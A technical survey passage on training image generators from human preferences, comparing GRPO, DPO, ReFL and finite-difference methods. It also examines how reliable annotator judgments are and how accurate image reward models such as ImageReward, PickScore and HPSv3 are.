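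The ablation also shows that much of the advantage over Flow-GRPO came from the sampler rather than from finite differences. Changing only the sampler raised the score at 200 epochs by 5.7 points, about half of the full method's lead. Flow-GRPO's sampler gives the network a slightly wrong noise level at each step. The replacement removes slightly too much noise, then adds back exactly enough to reach the intended level.

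When both methods used 40 sampling steps, the finite-difference method reached a chosen reward level 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It was 5 times as fast as Flow-GRPO's faster 10-step version. At equal rewards, both methods had lost about the same amount of variety. After very long training, Flow-GRPO's images developed grid-like patterns, and the finite-difference method's images became oversaturated.

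A separate comparison on PickScore covered more approaches, including ReFL, DDPO, reward weighting and several forms of DPO. The finite-difference method scored highest, at 23.76 after 400,000 generated images. The strongest DPO variant, which used newly generated pairs, scored 0.61 lower. McAllister and colleagues had to estimate how many images ReFL and DDPO had used, so the comparisons with those two methods are approximate. The finite-difference method was also trained on PickScore, so the results show how well each method optimizes that score rather than which images people prefer.

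### Replacing the reward model with a person

Because the finite-difference method compares two images at a time, a person can take the reward model's place. One of the researchers tried this for about four hours, choosing the better image in each of 3,200 newly generated pairs. The generator trained on these choices in 50 rounds of 64 pairs, without any stored preferences.

This is far less labeling than earlier policy gradient methods, such as Fan and colleagues' DPOK, would need. The pairs also come from the current generator, unlike in ordinary DPO.

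The only evidence is the published samples, which show the images changing over the 50 rounds. There are no ratings from other people, and the generator learned the taste of one researcher who knew what the experiment was for. The test shows that direct human feedback has become practical on this scale, but not that it produces better images than a reward model trained on many people's choices.

### A matched test on a different task

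Tighkhorshid and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison of a policy gradient and reward backpropagation, using the same reward, starting model, training data, batch size and number of epochs for both. They trained a fast generator to imitate a slow one, so the reward measured how closely the two generators' finished images matched. They measured this similarity with either one or four frozen image encoders.

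The table shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and the ± figures are the standard deviation across training runs.

| Generator | Encoders in the reward | Backpropagation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model, 8 steps | One | 21.7 ± 1.3 | 18.8 ± 2.0 |
| ImageNet model, 8 steps | Four | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 1.6 |
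| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 5 steps | One | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 27.4 ± 0.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 5 steps | Four | 29.6 ± 0.6 | 26.4 ± 0.8 |

The policy gradient had the better average in all four tests. On ImageNet, the variation between runs was large enough that its lead could be due to chance. Its lead was clear on Stable Diffusion, where backpropagation with one encoder did no better than the untrained five-step generator, which had an FID of 31.5. Results on measures of variety were less consistent, and backpropagation scored slightly better on some of them.

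To fit the calculation into 80 GB of memory, Tighkhorshid and colleagues passed the reward gradient through only part of the trajectory. They also used a deterministic sampler for backpropagation and a random one for the policy gradient. The two methods therefore differed in more than how they estimated the gradient. The reward was also unrelated to human preferences. Imitating a slow generator in five or eight steps probably requires changes at every step, which would particularly disadvantage truncated backpropagation.

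### How much does speed matter?

Wang and Pang compared DiffusionRVGE with DiffusionNFT and the finite-difference method on the same hardware, starting from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained each run on one reward, and the table gives the GPU-hours each run took to reach a target.

| Target | DiffusionRVGE | DiffusionNFT | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore of 23.20 | 14.3 | 29.7 | 109.3 |
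| PickScore of 23.50 | 38.2 | 98.5 | Not reached in 113 |
| 95% accuracy in writing text | 4.1 | 25.6 | Not tested |
| 90% accuracy on GenEval | 22.8 | 102.0 | Not tested |

DiffusionRVGE was 2.1 to 6.2 times as fast as DiffusionNFT on these targets. The finite-difference method was also slower than DiffusionRVGE, but part of that gap may come from its standard settings, which use 40 sampling steps per training image, while DiffusionRVGE uses 10. All three methods use only the reward's value, so the experiment doesn't show how they compare with reward backpropagation.

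A model can reach its target quickly and still produce poor images. The text accuracy of DiffusionRVGE's text-writing model rose to 98%, but the model often replaced the requested scene with large text on a flat background. Its GenEval accuracy fell from 63% to 15%, and its average ImageReward score fell from 0.85 to −0.93.

Wang and Pang then added PickScore, the CLIP score and HPS-v2.1 to the reward to set a minimum standard for image quality. Text accuracy was still 97%, and the ImageReward score recovered to 0.87, but GenEval accuracy reached only 51%. This run took 41 GPU-hours, about twice as many as training on text alone. The choice of reward changed these images much more than the choice of algorithm is likely to.

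### DPO against GRPO

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compares DPO and GRPO using the same training data, reward models, and number of generated images per prompt. For DPO, the reward model turns those images into preference pairs.

DPO beat GRPO by an average of 11.5% on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects, attributes and relationships. These prompts resembled the ones used in training. GRPO did better on GenEval, whose prompts were less like the training prompts. DPO therefore seems to learn the training task better, while GRPO seems to transfer better to other prompts.

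This result may not apply to diffusion models. The experiment used an autoregressive generator, which produces an image one token at a time, as a language model produces text. This generator can compute the probability of a complete image exactly, so DPO doesn't need the denoising-error approximation used in Diffusion-DPO.

### What did the developers of large image models choose?

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names DPO, GRPO and learned reward models as the tools that align current image generators. Developers' technical reports explain some of these choices and show what a team found workable at full scale, but a team's account of its choice is weaker evidence than a published comparison.

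ByteDance's Seedream 2.0, from early 2025, uses a method similar to ReFL, with separate reward models for prompt agreement, appearance and text rendering. ByteDance also examined DPO and DDPO, and judged its own approach efficient and effective for optimizing several rewards at once. It made this choice before Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO appeared, so the choice isn't evidence of how ReFL compares with them.

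Alibaba chose differently a few months later, using DPO for most of its preference training and GRPO for a small final refinement, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). It relied on DPO mainly to save compute, since DPO can learn from stored data.

Tencent used all three approaches on HunyuanImage 3.0, a model with 80 billion parameters. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) assigns each a different purpose. After supervised training on selected images, the stages were:

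1. DPO, to reduce distorted shapes and visible artifacts.
2. MixGRPO, a version of GRPO that mixes random and deterministic sampling steps, to improve prompt agreement, realism and looks.
3. SRPO, a form of reward backpropagation, to correct oversaturated colors, inconsistent lighting and poor skin texture.
4. Reward distribution alignment, an in-house method that moves the generator's output closer to a set of high-reward images.

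More than 100 professional evaluators compared the finished model with others on 1,000 prompts. Its relative win rate was 14.1% over HunyuanImage 2.1, 5.0% over OpenAI's GPT-Image and 1.2% over Seedream 4.0. But the models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so these figures can't show how much any one stage contributed, or whether a different order of stages would have worked better.

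Alibaba's newer model relies more heavily on reinforcement learning. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with several rewards and reports better texture and realism, based on sample images. In the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give more detail and measure the improvement. They used a GRPO-based method to train one model for generating images and another for editing them, then trained a single model to imitate both.

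The final model gained 78 Elo points over the original in a text-to-image arena and 93 in an image-editing arena. Under the usual Elo formula, it would win about 61% and 63% of direct comparisons with the original. These gains are good evidence that the complete procedure helped, but they don't show that GRPO was better than DPO or reward backpropagation, because the published comparison is with the original model.

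Xu, Gao and colleagues also found that using classifier-free guidance during both image generation and the update made training unstable, and the images eventually collapsed. When they used it in neither stage, the model gradually lost artistic styles and knowledge of the world. They therefore used guidance to generate the training images but not in the update. Tighkhorshid and colleagues advise against this combination for PPO, because the update then calculates probabilities for a different policy from the one that produced the images.

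The design of the reward models may also have influenced Alibaba's choice. They are VLMs that can write out their reasoning before giving a score. Gradients cannot pass through that text, so these models suit GRPO better than ReFL.

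## How reliable are the human judgments?

People comparing the same two generated images often choose different ones. In the ImageReward project, which produced the reward model behind ReFL, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Disagreement can come from carelessness, unclear criteria or real differences in taste. Better instructions and more labels help with the first two, but they don't remove differences in taste.

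### From prompt to label

Xu and colleagues took their prompts from DiffusionDB, which holds 1.8 million. They measured how similar the prompts were to one another and selected 10,000 that covered a wide range. Each came with four to nine images. An annotator then went through three stages:

1. Prompt. The annotator chose a category, such as people or animals, and flagged prompts that were unclear or harmful.
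2. Single images. The annotator rated each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, for alignment (how well it matches the prompt) and for fidelity (whether things have their proper shape and the picture is free of errors). Harmlessness had no scale. The annotator ticked boxes for problems such as sexual or violent content.
3. Ranking. The annotator dragged the images into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot.

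The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's own ratings. Two images in the same slot count as a tie, so nine images yield at most 32 usable pairs out of a possible 36.

The annotators came from a professional annotation company and had to pass a test of how often they agreed with the researchers and the other annotators. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones to someone else. Collecting the 8,878 valid rankings took two months, even though only one person ranked the images for each prompt. Inspectors could catch rankings that broke the rules, but with one ranking per prompt, there is no way to tell how many other people would have chosen differently.

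The criteria often conflict, so the researchers wrote rules for annotators. Fidelity and harmlessness usually came before alignment with the prompt. For example, if the prompt requests a cat dressed as Napoleon, a beautiful portrait of a general with no cat would normally rank above an image of the cat with a mangled face. The exception was an image that matched the prompt clearly better and had only slight flaws, with no malformed body or sensitive content. A cat with a slightly blurred hat would therefore rank above the general.

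The guide for HPD v2, the dataset behind *Human Preference Score v2*, sets similar priorities. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", annotators were to prefer an image whose horns had turned into elf ears over one with a distorted body. They were to choose based on how well the images matched the prompt only when two images were about equally attractive.

Such rules make labels more consistent by replacing each annotator's priorities with the researchers'. Someone who needs a textbook illustration may care more about how well the image matches the prompt than about its beauty, and these labels would predict that person's choices badly.

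### What does 65% agreement mean?

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs from 40 separate prompts. Annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time and with researchers equally often, while researchers agreed among themselves 71.2% of the time. The researchers may have understood the criteria better because they wrote them, but the difference is uncertain because the researchers' agreement rate has a spread of 11 percentage points.

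A simple model turns agreement into an error rate. Assume that every pair has one correct answer and that each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.653$$

which gives p ≈ 0.78. About 22% of single labels would then be wrong. A majority vote among five such annotators would be right about 92% of the time, which is a strong reason to collect several labels per pair. If the disagreement is about taste, however, there is no single correct answer, and the vote only shows which taste is more common.

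The model also treats all pairs as equally difficult, which they aren't. Ten people ranked every group of images in HPD v2's test set. When comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, they agreed 93% of the time, but when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Stable Diffusion 1.4, they agreed only 65% of the time. An agreement rate therefore depends on the images as well as the people, and a dataset with more pairs in which one image is clearly better will look more reliable.

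### Volunteers, contractors and filters

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. Users of a web app wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. The researchers recruited users through social media, required them to sign in, and banned those who judged unreasonably fast. They gathered 968,965 judgments from 6,394 users.

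These users knew what they had hoped to see, while outsiders can only guess from the prompt. When friends and colleagues of the researchers judged the same pairs, they matched the users' choices with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for random answers. The random figure is above 50% because the scoring gives half credit when only one of the two answers is a tie. Some of the apparent disagreement about quality may therefore arise because outsiders don't know what the user intended.

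This realism comes with less control over the data. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples came from prompts that appeared more than 50 times, although these made up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues compensated by giving less weight to examples from frequent prompts when they trained PickScore.

The first HPD dataset also used volunteers, the Discord users whose choices trained the first HPS. For HPD v2, the researchers hired 50 labelers and 7 quality checkers. They required no fixed level of agreement with the checkers, so a candidate who often disagreed could still be hired by explaining their choices well. Each of the 107,515 training groups contained four images ranked by one labeler, which produced 645,090 comparisons in total.

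Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, were stricter. For HPDv3, they had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs and admitted only annotators who answered at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs correctly. A guesser would pass 0.6% of the time. But a careful person whose taste matched the reference answers on 80% of pairs would fail 37% of the time, so the test excludes some careful people with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

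Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence above 95% went into training. If confidence means the share of people who chose the same image, only unanimous pairs would qualify, since even 18 votes out of 19 is just under 95%. The filter removes many errors, but it also removes pairs on which people's tastes differ. It did not apply to the part of HPDv3 that came from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, where each label was one user's selection.

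Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2. The HPD v2 figure is evidently different from the agreement rate in *Human Preference Score v2*, since it is below the lowest agreement reported there for any two generators, 61.6%. HPDv3 includes high-quality photographs and a wider range of generators, so some of its higher convergence may come from easier comparisons.

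The newest dataset in the series, HPDv3++, accompanies *HPSv3++* (2026). Qwen-Image generated all of its images, six for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators compared pairs twice, once for how well the images followed the prompt and once for appearance, so they didn't have to weigh one against the other. Group leaders inspected the results, and technical staff made further spot checks.

Two automatic judges, a VLM and the HPSv3 reward model, then evaluated the same pairs. When both contradicted the human label, the researchers discarded it. This cut the text-following labels from 145,000 to 95,000 and the appearance labels from 164,000 to 117,000, a loss of 31% overall. Two judges choosing independently at random would both contradict a label 25% of the time. Either many human labels were wrong, or the two judges tend to differ from people in the same way. The filtering results don't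 show which explanation is right, and filtering makes the remaining labels agree more with HPSv3, which the new reward model was supposed to improve on.

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) collect scores instead of choices. Annotators rate alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, using a guide with 15 to 20 example images for each whole-number score on each scale. They then compare similarly scored images for the same prompt, and raise or lower one image's score by half a point if they see a difference. Quality controllers review the work, and only annotators whose audited accuracy exceeds a threshold contribute to the training data.

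Jin and colleagues argue that a distribution of scores describes a visual preference better than a single number does. But most of their training images have only one human score, so the reward model has to infer the distribution. The test images have several scores each, and the researchers drop the highest and lowest before combining the rest. If five people give 2, 4, 4, 4.5 and 4.5, they drop the 2 whether it was a mistake or the person strongly disliked the picture.

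### Does the format matter?

Several teams have measured agreement for other formats. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the overall preference with a checklist of 61 yes-or-no questions about each image, with more than ten examples to explain each judgment. In *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), trained experts scored edited images from 1 to 4.

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, asked the same five people to label videos both by comparing pairs and by marking single videos pass or fail. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, compared rankings of edited images by four experts working alone with rankings by four pairs of experts who discussed the images first.

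In the table, κ (kappa) and α (alpha) are measures that equal 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Format | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking split into pairs (ImageReward) | Overall preference between images | 65.3% |
| Pairwise comparison (SoliReward) | Videos | 54.7%, κ = 0.35 |
| Pass or fail (SoliReward) | Videos | 77.3%, κ = 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no checklist (VisionReward) | Specific features of images | 89.3% |
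| Four-point scale (EditReward) | Whether an edit followed the instruction | α = 0.67 |
| Four-point scale (EditReward) | Visual quality of an edit | α = 0.60 |
| Ranking alone (EditScore) | Overall quality of an edit | 79.1% |
| Ranking after discussion (EditScore) | Overall quality of an edit | 90.3% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the rate of chance agreement varies. If a checklist question asks about a rare fault and 90% of the answers are no, two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. VisionReward's 89% agreement may therefore be high largely because many of its questions have lopsided answers. Chance also explains part of the gap between pass-or-fail judgments and comparisons in SoliReward. Its κ values imply that random answers would agree about 55% of the time on pass or fail and 30% on comparisons. Pass-or-fail judgments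 are still more consistent after correcting for chance, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

For judgments of beauty, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that individual rankings were closer to the group's when people compared pairs of images than when they scored single images. Scoring did worse because annotators used the five-point scale differently. One annotator's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Comparisons remove this variation, because a strict person who gives two images 2 and 3 and a generous one who gives them 4 and 5 both prefer the second image.

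The two results are consistent if the best format depends on the question. It is fairly clear from a single video whether a body is deformed, and comparing two deformed bodies is harder than judging one. Beauty has no obvious threshold, so it helps to have a second image for comparison.

Discussion had its largest effect when experts checked whether an edit had left the rest of the picture unchanged. The share of judgments on which all four agreed rose from 82.9% to 95.0%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to small background changes that one person misses and another notices. But each discussed ranking drew on two people, so combining two separate opinions without discussion would probably have produced some of the improvement. Discussion can also hide a real difference in taste if one partner gives way.

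### Separating mistakes from taste

According to *Human Preference Score v2*, it is usually hard to tell whether a divergent choice reflects an error or a different aesthetic standard. But the faults that Luo and colleagues' experts caught through discussion were mostly oversights rather than differences in taste, since both partners could see them once someone pointed them out.

Unclear criteria often come from the prompt. One DiffusionDB prompt contains both "renaissance oil painting" and "hyperrealist", so two attentive people could follow it and choose different images. The HPD v2 team had ChatGPT rewrite such prompts as plain sentences. Combining several criteria into one verdict also makes judgments unclear. Wu, Jiang and colleagues found that when two edits tied, often one followed the instruction better and the other looked better.

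Separate criteria don't remove all disagreement. In EditReward, trained experts with a written standard agreed less about visual quality than about whether an edit followed the instruction. Wu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to visual quality being more subjective. Visual quality could also be harder to see, but taste plausibly explains part of the difference.

The clearest test of taste is whether a person's unusual choices are consistent, because a liking for muted colors helps predict what somebody will choose next and random mistakes don't. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) introduces a dataset built for this purpose, PAMELA, which has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, with about 15 people rating each image. For a new user, the paper's model uses a small set of images the person has rated to find people in the training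 data who liked similar images, then combines what it learned about them. It also uses information such as age and gender.

For 27 people absent from training, the personalized model correctly predicted which of two images a person would rate higher 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, which uses no information about the individual, was correct 64.3% of the time. Training on similar images may explain some of this lead, but the two models were almost equally accurate at predicting the group's average preference, at 68.0% and 67.7%. The personal information therefore seems to have helped, which means that some of the disagreement between people was a matter of taste. But the gain was only two percentage points, so most of the preferences that either model could predict were shared across people.

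Other researchers use Pick-a-Pic, which records an anonymous identity for each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a personal reward to each of the 631 users with the most choices and tests it on 50 held-out choices per user. Such heavy users may have unusually well-formed tastes. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) infers a person's criteria from a few earlier choices and states them in words before judging a new pair, which avoids training a separate model for each person.

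### Who makes the judgments?

The annotators behind these datasets are a narrow group. Of HPD v2's 57 contractors, 32 were women, 50 were under 35, and none were required to have training in art. In ImageReward's team, 95.8% had at least a college-level education. They worked with Chinese machine translations of the prompts, and their guide advised them to search the web for Western artists they didn't know. The guide also described nudity as generally considered inappropriate in a Chinese cultural setting, and allowed it only where the prompt called for art. A team elsewhere might have set a different rule, which the reward model would then have learned.

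*Back to the Communities* (2025) asked people from several countries to evaluate images of their own cultures. In the South Korean group, only the youngest participant marked several images as demeaning, because of how they depicted double eyelids and reinforced judgments based on looks. A majority vote would have discarded this objection. Groups with more similar members generally agreed more, so high agreement can come from the members' similarity as well as from a clear standard.

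Differences between countries' ratings in *CulturalFrames* (2025) could come from gender as well as culture. The study recruited 390 raters in ten countries, but women made up 22% of the Chilean group and 68% of the Chinese one. HPD v2 can't show how much gender matters, because the researchers published the annotators' overall makeup but did not record who made each choice.

The effect of expertise is just as hard to isolate. HPDv3's artists reached 80% convergence on their 600 pairs, but ordinary annotators did not label the same pairs under the same conditions. Experts may agree because they are more careful or because they share a professional taste that the public doesn't.

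### What averaging hides, and why people still do it

Suppose 60% of people prefer a photographic style for some prompt and 40% prefer a painted one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the photographic image then scores log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the painted one. The difference would be the same if everyone preferred the photographic style but chose the wrong image 40% of the time.

Training then exaggerates the majority's lead, because in the ideal solution of RLHF, probability grows exponentially with reward. If both styles were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, a 60–40 split in taste makes the photographic style 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely as the painted one, so about 98% of the images are photographic.

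Xu and colleagues acknowledged that one reward model can't represent the variety of human taste, and suggested training several. Maerten and colleagues used their personal predictor to rewrite prompts for individual users. In their user study, people preferred images optimized for them to images optimized for someone else.

Averaging people's judgments is still useful. It cancels careless errors, as the majority-vote calculation shows, and nearly everybody dislikes many of the same faults. A generator also often has to serve new users it knows nothing about. PAMELA's results suggest that a shared standard is a reasonable starting point, since HPSv3 came within two points of a model with access to each person's ratings. Averaging does the most harm when a prompt leaves the style open and people want different things.

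### Why labels age

Preference labels can become less useful with age, both for training reward models and for DPO. ImageReward's annotators found malformed bodies in about 21% of the images, so many of their choices were between a malformed figure and a well-formed one. A reward model learns little from those choices about how to compare two well-formed figures from a newer generator that differ only in lighting or skin texture. Maerten and colleagues warn that an outdated reward model may even steer a generator back toward the look of older images.

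New labels are also harder to collect. HPD v2 showed that people agree less when two images are close in quality, and images from one good generator tend to be close. Each pair then needs more annotators to reach the same certainty. HPDv3++ has this difficulty because it compares only images from the same generator, as GRPO does during training.

Researchers still use old labels. *FestDPO* (2026) trains few-step generators on 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic's second version, whose images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL. Ma and colleagues tried to keep HPDv3 useful for longer by adding 57,759 high-quality photographs, which set a standard that most generators couldn't reach. But photographs can't set a standard for images of a dragon or a city on Mars, and Kirstain and colleagues regard pictures that no camera could take as the main use of image generators.

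## How are image reward models built, and how accurate are they?

Developers build an image reward model by taking a network that already relates images to text and fine-tuning it on pairs of images labeled with the one people preferred. The reward model's abilities therefore depend on both the original network and the labels. On older test sets, reward models are about as reliable as a single annotator. On harder pairs from newer image generators, widely used open reward models choose the image people preferred at most about 60% of the time.

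### From CLIP to vision-language models

The simplest designs use CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder produces a list of numbers, f for the image and g for the prompt, and the score is their cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{f\cdot g}{\|f\|\,\|g\|}$$

The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. PickScore and HPSv2 keep this design and fine-tune the encoders so that preferred images score higher. Scoring is fast, but the image encoder processes the image without using the prompt. If its output omits which of two mugs is red, the comparison can't recover that detail.

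ImageReward uses BLIP, a network related to CLIP. Cross-attention combines the image and text features, and a small network called a scoring head turns the result into one number. When Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same preferences, accuracy on test pairs was 65.1% for BLIP and 63.0% for CLIP. BLIP matched CLIP with an eighth of the training data, but it overfitted quickly, so Xu and colleagues froze some of its layers.

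For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues replaced these encoders with a VLM, Qwen2-VL. The scoring head gives each image a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, which represents uncertainty. The predicted chance that people prefer the first image is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, averaged over both distributions:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(r_1-r_2)\big],\qquad r_i\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,s_i^2)$$

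If the means differ by 1 and there is no uncertainty, P is 73%. If both standard deviations are 1, P falls to about 68%. A label that contradicts the prediction then has less effect on the scores, which limits the damage from mistaken labels.

*HPSv3++* replaces HPSv3's VLM with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and trains in two stages. The first stage adds preferences about images from Qwen-Image while preserving what HPSv3 had learned. Each update computes one gradient from the new data and one from the old, then removes any part of the new gradient that opposes the old one. For example, if the new gradient is (3, −1) and the old one is (0, 1), the update uses (3, 0). In the second stage, the scoring head also receives an estimate of the generator's capability, inferred from the image, and a number indicating how far reinforcement learning has progressed.

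### Reading the score from the word "yes"

A VLM already assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can score images without a new head. ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing a CLIP reward model with VLMs that receive a question about the image. The reward is the normalized probability that the answer is "yes". If the only alternative is "no", and the network's raw outputs for the two words are $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$, the reward is

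$$r = \sigma(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})$$

Outputs of 2.0 and 0.5 would give a reward of σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

Z-Reward, from Jin and colleagues, applies the same idea to a rating scale. It averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, and another has 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The averages are 4.0 and 4.3, but a model that printed its most likely score would give both images a 4. Jin and colleagues found that the reward model was more accurate when trained with these averages than with printed scores.

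### Why does ReFL narrow the choice?

ReFL needs a reward that gives a useful gradient at every pixel. The probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" changes smoothly with the image, so a gradient can pass from it through the model to the pixels. Similarity scores and scoring heads also provide a usable gradient. Written verdicts and object counts don't, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves them unchanged.

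If a VLM writes an explanation before its score, the score still has a gradient with respect to the image as long as the explanation is held fixed, but that gradient leaves out how a different image would have changed the explanation. Writing the explanation also slows scoring. Jin and colleagues trained 9-billion-parameter models to reason before scoring, and these models wrote about 750 tokens per judgment.

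Z-Reward therefore uses a 27-billion-parameter teacher that reasons in writing and a 9-billion-parameter student that learns to predict the teacher's score probabilities in a single token. On Jin and colleagues' own test set, the teacher agreed with people on 89.6% of pairs and the student on 88.6%. A model of the student's size trained only on human scores reached 74.6%. Jin and colleagues then used the student to tune an image generator with a ReFL-style method. On 400 prompts, the share of judgments favoring the tuned generator was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share favoring the untuned one.

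*RationalRewards* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter VLM that keeps the written rationale. The model predicts preferences better than every open scalar reward model the paper compares it with, and nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. Like Alibaba's reasoning reward models, it is better suited to GRPO than to ReFL.

Even a differentiable reward can have too small a slope. The slope of a "yes" probability p with respect to the difference between the two raw outputs is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Excellent images therefore produce little further change, much as they do under the cap on ImageReward's scores in ReFL. But the slope is just as small at p = 0.01, so images with a very low "yes" probability also produce little change.

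### What can a reward model perceive?

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) tests perception by keeping the image the same and changing its caption. For example, if a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, the correct caption should get a higher reward than one with the positions reversed. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and guessing would give 50%. The last column shows a VLM without preference training, whose reward is its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image fits the caption.

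| What differs between the captions | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An added object or attribute | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| Swapped objects or attributes | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 95.7 |
| Positions of objects | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| Number of objects | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |

The older reward models usually detect when a caption mentions something that isn't in the picture, but they score close to chance on position and on this counting test. HPSv3 is much better at position, but the general-purpose VLM outperforms it on all four tests. Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences weakens a VLM's visual understanding.

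The comparison with HPSv3 is imperfect evidence for this. Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's starting point, but Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL. Reward models also don't learn from ordinary preference training how scores for different prompts should compare. But visual understanding also fell when Su and colleagues fine-tuned another VLM themselves on ImageReward's data, even with methods meant to limit this loss.

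In that experiment, training the "yes" probability preserved most of the model's visual understanding but made its preference predictions about 2 percentage points less accurate than a scoring head's. The loss function may partly explain the lower accuracy. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between two probabilities. Because that difference can't exceed 1, the predicted probability that one image is preferred can't exceed 73%.

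### How high could accuracy go?

ImageReward is 65.1% accurate, compared with 54.8% for the CLIP score. Its annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time, but a reward model could exceed that rate, which is low partly because both annotators in a pair make mistakes. Under a simple error model in which each annotator is correct 78% of the time, a perfect reward model would match 78% of a single annotator's labels.

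An accuracy of 65.1% then means that ImageReward gives the correct answer about 77% of the time, since 0.77 × 0.78 + 0.23 × 0.22 ≈ 0.65. It is about as reliable as one annotator and could still improve. The maximum possible accuracy on this test could differ somewhat from 78%, because Xu and colleagues took their test prompts from annotators who agreed unusually well with the researchers, and some disagreements are about taste.

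Ranking whole generators is easier than ranking single images, since errors on single images partly cancel in the average. Xu and colleagues had people rank six generators using 100 prompts, and average ImageReward scores gave the same order. The CLIP score ranked Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, although people had ranked it fourth.

Newer test sets give less favorable results. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses images from recent generators, including GPT-Image and Imagen 4. Nine VLM judges first compared each pair of images in both orders. The researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, since easy pairs don't distinguish good judges from poor ones. Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair, and the researchers removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear preference. On the 1,000 text-to-image pairs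 that remained, human agreement was 95.3%.

The table compares these results with accuracy on two older test sets, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *DRM*. The CLIP versions may differ between columns.

| Reward model | ImageReward test set | HPDv3 test set | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
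| PickScore | 61.6% | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.9% | 60.2% |

The annotators nearly always agreed, so label noise can't explain HPSv3's 60.2% accuracy. But the benchmark is deliberately hard for automatic judges, so its figures don't represent accuracy on an ordinary mix of images. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on older images may also transfer poorly to new ones.

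General-purpose VLMs did better when given detailed instructions. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, scored 64.1%, GPT-5 70.5% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%. Preference training still helps a small VLM, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4% with instructions alone, while UnifiedReward, a reward model built on it, scored 59.8%.

HPSv3++ has no published result on this benchmark, but it reached 86.7% on HPDv3, almost 10 points above HPSv3. Its accuracy was 76.5% after the first training stage, so the improvement came from the second, which adds the estimate of the generator's capability. When two images come from different generators, that estimate could help predict the winner with little analysis of the images themselves. That can't fully explain the improvement, because accuracy also rose from 79.8% to 88.1% on text-following pairs made entirely by Qwen-Image.

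### Why might accurate reward models train generators badly?

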